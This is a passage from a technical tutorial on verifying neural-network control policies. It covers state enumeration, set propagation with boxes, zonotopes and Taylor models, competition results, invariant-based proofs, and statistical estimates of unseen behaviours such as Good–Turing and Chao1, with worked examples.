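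One millisecond per state is realistic for a small network. The bridge study took about 1.8 milliseconds per state, and the obstacle model on a 10 × 10 grid took 3.1. Larger policies can be far slower. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used language models as policies, with fixed random seeds so that each state always gave the same action. One model that writes out its reasoning took 15,276 seconds to list the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. At that rate, listing the million states of the side room would take 28 years.

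Memory can limit this method before time does. Gross et al. (2022) built the chain for the obstacle model on a 12 × 12 grid in less than two hours on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but the model checker then failed on the chain's 3 million states and 89 million transitions. Running many queries in parallel would shorten the building time but would not shrink the chain.

The underlying difficulty is state explosion, in which the number of states multiplies with each new variable. A third obstacle on the 10 × 10 grid would increase the number of arrangements from a million to 100 million. The state of a robot arm with seven joints includes an angle and a speed for each joint. Even if the analyst rounds each of these to one of ten values, there are 10¹⁴ combinations, and listing them all at 1 millisecond each would take about 3,200 years. If the closed loop entered only one combination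 in a million, listing those would take about 28 hours, so the running time depends heavily on what fraction of the combinations the policy reaches. The analyst usually can't know this fraction before starting, although some methods stop early and prove a bound on the probability of what they left out.

### When the finite model is wrong

Like any proof about a model, a complete listing can be wrong about the real system, for example if the analyst has left out a transition. The sepsis model could be wrong because its probabilities come from records made between 2001 and 2012, and Gross warns that treatment has changed since. He also notes that grouping patients into clusters loses clinical detail. The benchmark's developers advise against using it to guide medical practice.

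Imprecise sensors are easier to handle. Suppose a taxi's gauge can't distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10. Gross et al. (2022) then allow every action that the policy would take at any of those levels. This produces a small decision process instead of a chain, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of each event. The actual probability lies between these if the rest of the model is right.

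Rounding a continuous system to a finite one can cause worse errors. Suppose a robot moves 4 centimetres per step towards a goal 1 metre away, and the analyst rounds its position to the nearest 10 centimetres after every step. The robot moves from 0 to 4, which rounds back to 0. The search finds only one state and ends with an empty frontier, so the model checker computes a probability of 0 for reaching the goal, although the real robot gets there in 25 steps. A finer grid would fix this example but add more states. No grid of single points covers all the positions in between, so methods for continuous systems follow whole sets of states.

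## Propagating sets of states through a neural controller

Instead of following single positions, a program can move a whole interval of them forward at once. With several state variables the interval becomes a box, which gives each variable a lowest and a highest value. The basic algorithm is:

1. Enclose the allowed starts in a box.
2. Bound the network's output by finding a range that contains every action the policy can choose in the box.
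3. Bound the dynamics by finding a new box that contains every state these actions can lead to from any point in the old box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new box until the end of the horizon.

If every bound is sound, the boxes together form an over-approximation of the reachable set.

### Two steps by hand

Take the cart on its track again, this time without any disturbance, and give it a policy with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The units here compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the policy moves the cart by

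π(x) = −0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂.

The cart starts between 0 and 2 metres to the right of the centre. From 0 it stays at 0, from 1 metre it moves to 0.4, and from 2 metres it moves to 1. The next position increases with the current position x, so the true reachable set is 0 to 1 metre after one step and 0 to 0.4 metres after two.

The box calculation starts from the ranges of h₁ and h₂ over the starting interval, which are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1. The lowest action is −0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = −1.2 and the highest is −0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Adding these to the lowest and highest positions gives a next box from −1.2 to 2.2. In the second step, h₁ lies between 0 and 2.2, h₂ between 0 and 1.2, and the action between −1.32 and 0.24, so the box runs from −2.52 to 2.44. After two steps, the true set has shrunk to a fifth of its original width, while the box has more than doubled in width.

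The box grows because the calculation treats these quantities as independent, although they all depend on the same x. Its lower end after one step, −1.2, combines a cart at 0 with an action for a cart at 2 metres. The controller cannot produce that action even at 2 metres, because it requires h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, but h₂ is 1 when h₁ is 2.

These errors compound, and the distance from 1 metre to the upper end of the box grows by 20 per cent per step. After 20 steps the box extends to about 39 metres, although the real cart is less than a millionth of a metre from the centre.

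With two or more state variables, boxes also grow when the dynamics rotate the set. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. Drawing a new box after each of ten such turns multiplies the area by 1,024, even though the true set has not grown.

### Keeping track of what depends on what

One remedy is to carry the unknown starting position through the calculation as a symbol. Write x = 1 + e, where e can be any number from −1 to 1. Then h₁ = 1 + e exactly, and h₂ = max(0, e). This last function bends at zero, so the program encloses it between the parallel lines 0.5e and 0.5e + 0.5 by writing h₂ = 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25d, where d is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The next position is

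x + π(x) = 0.45 + 0.5e + 0.05d,

which lies between −0.1 and 1. Most of the error has gone, because the e in the position partly cancels the e in the action. A set in this form, a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, is a zonotope. Linear dynamics, including rotations, turn one zonotope exactly into another.

The drawback is that the number of unknowns grows. Every hidden unit whose activation is nonlinear over its current input range adds one, so a network with 192 hidden units could add 9,600 over 50 steps. Programs therefore merge the smaller terms from time to time, which makes the set looser again.

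Taylor models handle nonlinear dynamics by describing each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the error. For example, sin x is within 0.0003 of x − x³/6 for any x between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomial preserves the dependence on the starting values, but it can have many terms. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 35 terms in 4 variables and 455 in 12 variables. Raising the degree to 5 in 12 variables increases the count to 6,188. The error intervals can also grow from step to step.

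A program can also treat several steps as one optimisation problem, as Akinwande and colleagues do. It searches for the largest second position consistent with both steps, without first enclosing the cart's possible states in a box after step one, and this gives exactly 0 to 0.4. But the problem needs a yes-or-no variable for each bending unit at each step, and each variable can double the search.

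### Splitting the box

The simplest way to reduce the excess is to split the starting box into smaller pieces, as in the first cart example. For the cart, halving the width of the pieces halves the excess at each end after one step. The table compares the methods, with bounds rounded outwards.

| | True range | One box | One zonotope | Twenty boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0 to 1 | −1.2 to 2.2 | −0.1 to 1 | −0.06 to 1.06 |
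| After 2 steps | 0 to 0.4 | −2.52 to 2.44 | −0.1 to 0.46 | −0.12 to 0.55 |

Splitting each of n dimensions into k pieces gives kⁿ boxes. With 20 pieces per dimension and 1 millisecond per box, the cart's 20 boxes take 0.02 seconds, the 160,000 boxes for a system with four state variables take under three minutes, and the roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ boxes for a system with twelve take about 130,000 years.

Splitting only where it helps takes less computation, but can still produce many boxes. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* applied this approach to the mountain car, an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. If a box overlapped its own successor, the analysis could not rule out that the car stayed there forever, so the program split that box again. The analysis took 341,523 boxes for only two state variables.

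Bounding the network's outputs for all of these boxes took 73 seconds with the verification program ReluVal and 16 hours with another, Reluplex. Testing 100 random states per box took 173 seconds and missed an action that the policy could take in one of the boxes.

In the corridor, a single box around the robot's possible positions after the junction would cover all three routes and the walls between them, so the analysis would be inconclusive. If the program splits the range of wheel slips at 2 and 4 centimetres, it can follow each route separately. It then includes the side room even if the robot is very unlikely to take that route, and one box can cover thousands of the room's million states. But the clutter makes the robot's motion change abruptly at each contact, which may require many more splits.

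### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for programs that verify continuous systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural controllers. It covers four programs and 12 benchmarks, with all runs on the same 64-core server. The systems have up to 12 state variables, and the networks have at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers.

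CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the unknowns. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output with linear functions of the state and inserts these into Taylor models. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with ordinary zonotopes. In the table, "proved" means every run from the starting set meets the requirement, and "refuted" means the program found a run that violates it.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
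|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
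| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

At least one program settled ten of the 12 benchmarks for the full starting set, although the aircraft collision avoidance benchmark was simplified by fixing the pilot's choice of acceleration in advance. The airplane benchmark was quick to settle despite its 12 variables because a single run that violates the specification is enough to disprove it. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control steps.

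The quadrotor shows how much the starting set matters. CROWN-Reach had to split the set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after shrinking the set by a factor of 100 in each of six dimensions, to one trillionth of its volume. Even the full starting sets can be small. The unicycle's covers a patch of floor 0.05 units on a side, with almost no variation in heading or speed. A proof for such a set covers all runs that start inside it, but no others.

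Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety requirement, which ties the speed limit to the distance from the target. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", which would happen under any requirement. JuliaReach did succeed when the range of starting speeds was halved in both directions.

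The other difficult case is CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Its network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10-second horizon, and each action can add error. Only CORA proved anything, and only after shrinking the starting range to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the volume.

Training can make a policy easier to verify. For robot navigation, one of the two networks was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified this network about 180 times faster than the other, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for it, compared with 640 for the other.

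The fourth program, immrax, analyses a closed loop in which the network updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changed the result for a single pendulum. The other three programs proved it safe, but under continuous updates, a run from one corner of the starting set violates the requirement.

The set of solved cases has hardly changed since the 2025 competition. The main improvement is that JuliaReach is faster, taking 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40.

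### Working from both ends

Since errors compound, a shorter forward analysis is often tighter. Akinwande and colleagues' method, FABRIC, therefore stops the forward analysis early and covers the remaining steps by working backwards from the bad states.

Suppose a wall stands 2.3 metres to the right of the centre of the cart's track. The first forward box ends at 2.2 but the second ends at 2.44, so two forward steps don't settle whether the cart can hit the wall. The cart can reach the wall in one step only if 0.6x − 0.2 ≥ 2.3, so x must be at least 4.17. The first forward box contains no such position, which proves that the cart can't hit the wall in two steps.

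To prove that a system avoids a set of bad states for T steps, FABRIC works as follows:

1. Divide T into F forward steps and B backward steps. Akinwande and colleagues choose these by hand, with F at least three-quarters of T.
2. Compute over-approximations of the states reachable from the starts in up to F steps.
3. Compute over-approximations of the states from which some disturbance could lead to a bad state in up to B steps.
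4. If no forward set contains a bad state and the last forward set does not overlap any backward set, the system is safe.

Each backward step begins with the whole region in which the system operates. An optimiser finds the lowest and highest value of each variable from which the system could still enter the target. These bounds form a smaller box, and the program repeats the search inside it until the volume barely shrinks. On a six-variable model of aircraft attitude control, the resulting sets were more than 2,900 times smaller than those of an earlier method, HyBReach-MILP.

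To prove that the system reaches a goal, the program instead under-approximates the backward set, which contains the states from which the system reaches the goal under every disturbance. It samples candidate states, fits a box among the successful ones, and uses a forward over-approximation to check that the entire box enters the goal. If the last forward set fits inside this under-approximation, the system must reach the goal.

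The times below are for the largest network tested on each system. Forward analysis proves both requirements in one run, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Forward only, both requirements | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

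For both requirements together, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle and took about twice as long on attitude control. It was also slower on the cart, where forward analysis was already easy. On the unicycle it replaced only the last three of 50 forward steps. The competition programs proved a similar unicycle benchmark in about ten seconds, so FABRIC's precise optimisation may be a slow choice there, although the networks and computers differed.

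### Proofs without a time limit

All of these proofs hold only up to the horizon. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. In one step, the cart moves from anywhere between 0 and 2 metres to somewhere between 0 and 1, which is inside the original interval. Checking that single step therefore proves that a cart starting between 0 and 2 metres stays there forever.

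Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), apply this idea to neural controllers. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. An engineer first uses a logic for physical systems to prove that any controller obeying the envelope keeps the system within a safe invariant. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a condition on the network alone, which is that it outputs a permitted action in every state of the invariant. If the network meets this condition, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time, with no need to propagate sets.

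The resulting conditions contain polynomials, while standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, bounds the polynomials above and below with piecewise linear functions, divides the input space into regions and runs a standard verifier on each. It then checks every apparent violation against the original polynomials and discards any that are false.

Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each network has 270 ReLU units and covers the case of one previous advisory. The analysis covered height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet, with the other aircraft in level flight, and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories.

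| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0 | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | 0 | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
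| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, which brings the aircraft dangerously close six seconds later. The two safe results depend on the other aircraft flying level, since a partial search without this restriction found violations for those networks too. The exact check was also needed to rule out false violations that the linear bounds alone left in the "do not climb" network.

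Mosaic can list every violation because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and the inputs that produce this pattern form a region with flat sides. The cart's network has three such regions: below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. Within each region, an exact solver only has to consider the few input variables and can ignore the hundreds of units. The program can therefore go through all the regions and find every violation. (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe another program, NNV, that can build the complete set of violating inputs for a network.)

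The control envelope matters just as much, because it reduces the problem to one step. A network with 1,000 linear pieces can produce up to a million combinations of pieces over two steps and up to 10³⁰ over ten. Networks with smooth units, such as sigmoids, can't be divided into a finite number of linear pieces.

The list covers every state in the invariant where the network breaks the envelope's rule. It includes states that the aircraft might never enter from a particular start, so a region on the list does not by itself prove that a collision is reachable. The list can still reveal dangers that ordinary testing misses. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship in random wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

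## What simulated runs show about behaviours not yet seen

Listing states and propagating sets both require a model that a program can inspect. Simulation only requires running the closed loop, so it works for a policy of any size. A behaviour that never appears in the runs may still be reachable, but the runs give an upper bound on its probability.

### One named behaviour

Suppose the analyst names a behaviour in advance, such as "the robot enters the side room", and it does not occur in N independent runs. If its probability in each run is p, the chance of this outcome is (1 − p)^N, which is below 5 per cent whenever p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/N). With 95 per cent confidence, therefore,

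p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.00299. The 95 per cent means that an analyst who always computes the bound this way will be wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases. It is not the probability that this particular p lies below the bound, because that also depends on what the analyst had reason to believe before the runs.

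The corridor robot enters the side room with probability 0.001 per run, so the probability of seeing no entries in 1,000 runs is 0.999^1000 = 0.368. An analyst who saw none would not learn that the robot can enter the room, although their upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of entry would be correct. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one entry requires 2,995 runs. The times below assume 40 steps per run and 1 millisecond per step.

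| Behaviour | Probability | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B | 0.099 | 29 | 1.2 s |
| Entering the side room | 0.001 | 2,995 | 2 min |
| Getting stuck there, if 1 visit in 100 ends that way | 0.00001 | about 300,000 | 3.3 h |
| An event with one chance in a million | 0.000001 | about 3,000,000 | 33 h |

The number of runs needed to see a behaviour depends on its probability, not on the number of states, so simulation finds the side room in two minutes, while listing all million states takes 17. But 17 minutes is only enough for about 25,000 runs, which are likely to miss any behaviour with a probability much below 0.0001. For those rarer behaviours, listing every state is faster in this corridor, and it also gives exact probabilities.

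An analyst can test many named behaviours on the same runs with only slightly looser bounds. For 100 behaviours, allowing each bound a 0.05 per cent chance of error keeps the chance of any error to at most 5 per cent. The upper bound on the probability of a behaviour not seen in N runs then rises from 3/N to 7.6/N.

### All unseen behaviours together

The bound for a named behaviour doesn't cover behaviours that nobody has thought of. To cover those, the analyst needs the missing mass, the total probability of all behaviours that have not appeared in the sample. The observed frequencies can't supply it because they assign all the probability to behaviours already observed, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains.

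The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. According to *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), Turing was trying to break the Enigma cipher and wanted to check only some of the possible words, so he needed to know how likely a new word was to appear. Good published the method in 1953.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass comes from leaving out each run in turn and checking whether its behaviour appears in any of the others. The behaviour is absent from the others if it occurred exactly once in the whole sample. If f₁ behaviours occurred exactly once, this is true for f₁ of the N runs, so the estimate is f₁/N.

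The algebra is short. If behaviour i has probability pᵢ, it is absent from N runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the expected missing mass is

E[M(N)] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N.

In N + 1 runs, behaviour i appears exactly once with probability (N + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N. Adding these up over all behaviours and dividing by N + 1 gives the same sum, so

E[f₁(N + 1)] / (N + 1) = E[M(N)].

*Forking* (2026), a study of language-model training, uses this identity and points out that the average of the ordinary ratio f₁/N equals the expected missing mass after N − 1 runs. The ratio is therefore, on average, a slight overestimate of the missing mass after N runs. With a single run it always equals 1.

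Suppose five behaviours each occur exactly once in 1,000 runs of a policy. The estimated missing mass, which is the probability that the next run shows a new behaviour, is then 5/1,000, or one in 200.

The estimate is right on average but can be wrong every time. In the corridor, 1,000 runs are practically certain to include many on routes A and B, so only the side room matters:

| Runs entering the side room | Chance of this outcome | Estimate f₁/N | True missing mass |
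|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns both average 0.000368, as the identity requires, but the estimate is zero exactly when the room is still missing. Good warned that the method works well only if the sample is large and f₁ is not too small. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

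### A bound on the missing mass

An analyst who needs a guarantee can add a margin to the estimate. *The Voice of Optimization* uses a bound that holds with confidence 1 − β:

M ≤ f₁/N + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/β)/N).

For the example with five singletons and β = 0.05, the margin is 0.292, so the missing mass is at most 0.297. This bound is nearly sixty times the estimate and of little practical use. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 850,000 runs.

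A second batch of runs gives a much better bound. After the first 1,000 runs, the analyst fixes the list of observed behaviours and makes another 1,000 independent runs. The missing mass is then the probability that a new run shows a behaviour that isn't on the list. If this never happens in the second batch, the missing mass is at most 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence. If it happens five times, the usual exact upper limit for a proportion is about 0.0105. The analyst must choose the size of the second batch beforehand, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

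These bounds do not rule out unseen behaviours with small probabilities. If the system is a finite model with known transition probabilities, exploring part of it can give a bound that does not depend on a statistical confidence level.

### How many behaviours are missing

A missing mass of 0.005 could come from one unseen behaviour or a million. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed estimating the number of unseen behaviours, f₀, as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. In the example this is 25/4, or about six.

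The formula follows from three sums. Let λᵢ = Npᵢ be the number of times behaviour i should appear on average. For a rare behaviour, the chances of zero, one and two appearances are approximately e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). Summing each over all behaviours gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λᵢ)) (Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)),

which means E[f₁]² ≤ E[f₀] × 2E[f₂]. Dividing by 2E[f₂] shows that the expected number unseen is at least E[f₁]²/(2E[f₂]). The two sides are equal only if all behaviours are equally probable, and otherwise the formula aims too low.

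No formula based on these counts could give an upper bound on the number of unseen behaviours. Suppose the policy has further behaviours with a combined probability of 0.0001 per run. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of them appears in 1,000 runs, and the counts would then be the same whether there are ten of these behaviours or ten million. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues give this as Chao's reason for estimating only a lower bound.

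Even as an estimate of a lower bound, the estimate is unstable when the counts are small. If only one behaviour had appeared twice, it would have been 12.5 instead of 6.25. When f₂ is zero, the formula becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. If 5,000 equally rare behaviours have a combined probability of 0.005, a typical sample of 1,000 runs has f₁ = 5 and f₂ = 0, which gives an estimate of ten unseen behaviours.

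This version, called Chao1, assumes that each run has one label. If a run can count towards several behaviours, such as every marked state it enters, the equivalent estimate is Chao2, which is based on the number of runs in which each behaviour appears. The ratio f₁/N then estimates the average number of new behaviours in the next run, which can be greater than the probability that the run shows at least one.

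### From ecology to software testing

Ecologists have used such estimates for decades to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. Each input is treated as a captured animal, and its path through the program as the animal's species. For a control policy, the animal would be a run and the species would be the run's label.

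Before Böhme's framework, a tester who had fuzzed a program for a week without finding a fault had no good way to judge how strong that evidence was. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no amount of such testing gives any confidence that a program has no faults. His framework doesn't contradict this, because it puts an upper bound on the probability of finding a fault and leaves open whether one exists. It also lets the tester estimate how many more inputs would bring the probability of a new discovery below a target such as one in 100 million.

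Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs with the fuzzer AFL, using 8.2 months of computing time. He reports reasonably low bias and high precision, both of which improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

*Statistical Reachability Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2023) estimates the probability of reaching a particular program state that no run has reached. The Good–Turing estimate for every such state is f₁/N, which is an upper estimate because all unseen states share the missing mass. Lee and Böhme improve on it by using the program's structure.

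In the paper's example, all 1,000 runs reach state s₁ and three reach state s₃, but none goes on from s₁ to s₂ or from s₃ to s₄. The paper estimates the chance of each unseen step by Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number α to every count, and multiplies it by the share of runs that reach the preceding state. With α = 2, this gives 1 × 2/(1,000 + 4) = 0.0020 for s₂ and 0.003 × 2/(3 + 4) = 0.0009 for s₄. The paper gives 0.0006 for s₄ because it divides by 10 instead of 7. Either way, the estimate is lower for s₄ than for s₂ because so few runs reach s₃, even though 1,000 runs reached s₁ without going on to s₂ and only three reached s₃ without going on to s₄.

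When estimates were made with at most a tenth of the runs it would take, on average, to reach the target state, the structural method was wrong by less than a factor of 10, Laplace smoothing alone by a factor of about 19, and Good–Turing by about 260. Using the structural method for a learned policy would require a graph of the possible transitions, which a finite model of the system contains but the policy's network does not.

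### When the tester steers the runs

The Good–Turing argument relies on taking any run out of the sample and treating it as the next one, which is valid if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers deliberately break this condition. They keep the inputs that reached new code and alter them to produce more, so each result changes the probabilities of later ones.

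If a tester repeats the starting conditions whenever the robot does something new, and the new behaviour always recurs, every behaviour on the list is counted at least twice. The number of behaviours seen exactly once, f₁, is then zero, and so is the estimated missing mass, however much remains unseen. Running a policy without randomness 1,000 times from the same start is similarly misleading because it produces only one distinct run.

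Guided runs are still good for finding witnesses, as long as the tester doesn't override the policy, but the estimates need separate, unguided runs.

There is an exception if the tester changes the distribution in a known way and corrects for it. In the corridor, the tester could draw slips of more than 4 centimetres in half of all runs, instead of one in 1,000, and give each of these runs a weight of 0.002. The tester would then need about 600 runs, rather than 300,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the robot get stuck in the side room. This technique, called importance sampling, only helps if the tester already suspects that large slips matter.

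### Tests of the estimators

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues examined week-long trials of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. The number of covered branches levelled off for only one program. For 22 of them it grew linearly with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in testing time found about as many new branches as the previous one. They also tested seven estimators of the total number of reachable branches, including three versions of Chao's. All seven gave estimates that were too low, as the fuzzers reached the predicted maximum and then kept finding new branches.

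Part of the problem is that nobody knows the true maximum for a large program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose to generate artificial programs whose reachable parts are known by construction, and check whether the true number falls within the 90 per cent confidence interval of each of 12 estimators. They also plan to vary how the data from 32 real programs are grouped, for example by hour instead of by quarter of an hour. A reliable estimator should give about the same result either way.

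In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues propose a 2026 test of whether guidance causes the underestimates. They plan to run the same fuzzer with and without guidance and compare the estimates at the point where f₁ = f₂. Earlier researchers had suggested that guidance has little effect by then, and that f₁ is an upper limit on the number unseen from then on. Both papers are registered reports, which describe planned experiments, so neither contains results.

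The f₁ = f₂ rule can be proved if all behaviours are equally probable. With 1,000 such behaviours, f₁ and f₂ become equal after about 2,000 runs, when about 271 behaviours have appeared once, 271 twice and 135 not at all. The rule fails in the corridor. After 100 runs, routes A and B have usually both appeared several times, so f₁ and f₂ are equal at zero, but there is still a 90 per cent chance that no run has entered the side room.

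### Use with learned policies

No published work appears to apply Good–Turing or Chao1 to the behaviours of a learned control policy. *The Voice of Optimization* comes fairly close. It solves many versions of an optimisation problem, records the strategy behind each solution, and uses Good–Turing to bound the probability that the next version will need a strategy not yet recorded.

The same method can be used for policies, and it suits them better than programs under guided fuzzing because independent simulated runs are easy to produce. Choosing the labels is harder. Suppose the analyst treats every sequence of slips as its own behaviour for the robot whose wheels slip with probability one half at each of 20 steps. Nearly all of 1,000 runs are then singletons, and the missing mass is about 0.999. If the analyst instead labels each run only by its number of slips, the expected missing mass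 for the same number of runs is about 0.0012. Both figures are correct, so a reported missing mass means little without its labelling. With continuous states, it may be more useful to measure how far the unseen states lie from the seen ones.

*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes another practical limitation. Good–Turing helps mainly with rare items, so an analyst who wants the probability of each behaviour, not just the missing mass, has to choose a count above which to use ordinary frequencies.

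### Statistical model checking on a racetrack

Researchers use sampling on learned policies to study behaviours that the analyst has named. Statistical model checking simulates many runs, checks a property on each, and estimates the property's probability and a margin of error. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) recommends statistical model checking over measuring how often a policy agrees with an expert, because agreement rates can hide a disastrous mistake, as they did with the revised taxi network.

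*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of statistical model checking for neural policies. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic) applies statistical model checking to other systems with neural controllers, because exhaustive search does not scale to them.

Gros and colleagues tested their method on Racetrack, a driving game on a grid. At each step the car can change its horizontal and vertical speed by at most one square per step, which gives nine actions. On the slippery road, an action fails with probability 0.2, leaving the speed unchanged. The car crashes if it hits a wall or leaves the grid. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

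For each square of the track, the analysis goes as follows:

1. Place the car on the square with speed zero.
2. Query the network for an action and let the model draw the next state at random.
3. Repeat step 2 until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has taken 10,000 steps.
4. Make further runs until the estimated probability is within 0.01 of the true one with 95 per cent confidence.

The number of runs varied from square to square because sampling stopped once the estimate was precise enough. Fixing the number in advance for this precision would take ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. With early stopping, the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 runs for a crash probability of 0.5 and about 1,800 for one of 0.05. Half-trained policies were therefore the slowest to analyse, because their outcomes varied between runs, while poor policies consistently crashed and good ones consistently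 reached the goal.

The researchers coloured each square by its estimated crash probability. On the smallest of three tracks, this was mostly below 0.1, though higher at the left turn before the goal. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over large parts of the track.

The maps also showed failures that were not visible in the training score. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one policy's average score and overall chance of reaching the goal rose slightly, but its chance from an area near the start fell below 0.25. Another policy, trained only from the starting line of a ring-shaped track, happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part. The project page for *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes a follow-up in which the researchers ran this analysis at intervals during training and then concentrated training on the weak regions.

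They also enlarged one track until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per square hardly changed, but each run took longer, so the time per square grew in proportion to the track's size. The whole study took 158,377 processing hours because it covered every square for many policies and several track sizes. It still left out most states, because each run began with the car standing still.

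*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method treats the network as a black box but needs a formal, executable model of the task. The margin of 0.01 is also too wide for rare events, since a crash probability of 0.001 could still be estimated as zero.

### When the conditions change

All these bounds and estimates apply only to the distribution that produced the runs. Gros and colleagues repeated their analysis of one track with actions failing half the time instead of a fifth of the time. A separate exact calculation gave the best chance any policy could have of reaching the goal under these conditions. The trained policy came close to that chance only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere.

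If new conditions make no run more than k times as probable as before, they make no behaviour more than k times as probable either. An analyst can therefore multiply the old bound on a behaviour's probability by k and use the result under the new conditions. For example, if a polished floor makes large slips more common but makes no run more than ten times as probable, a bound of 0.003 from the old floor becomes 0.03.

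No value of k works for runs that were impossible under the old conditions. The corridor's Markov chain contains no slip of more than 5 centimetres, so even a billion simulated runs give no upper bound on how often the robot would hit the wall on a floor with larger slips.

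## Outlining a continuous reachable set from samples

Counting labelled runs gives the probability of a new behaviour but not its location. When the states are continuous, the analyst can instead estimate the reachable set by drawing an outline around the states that sampled runs reach. The outline can leave out reachable states, include unreachable ones, or do both.

### A padded hull around the endpoints

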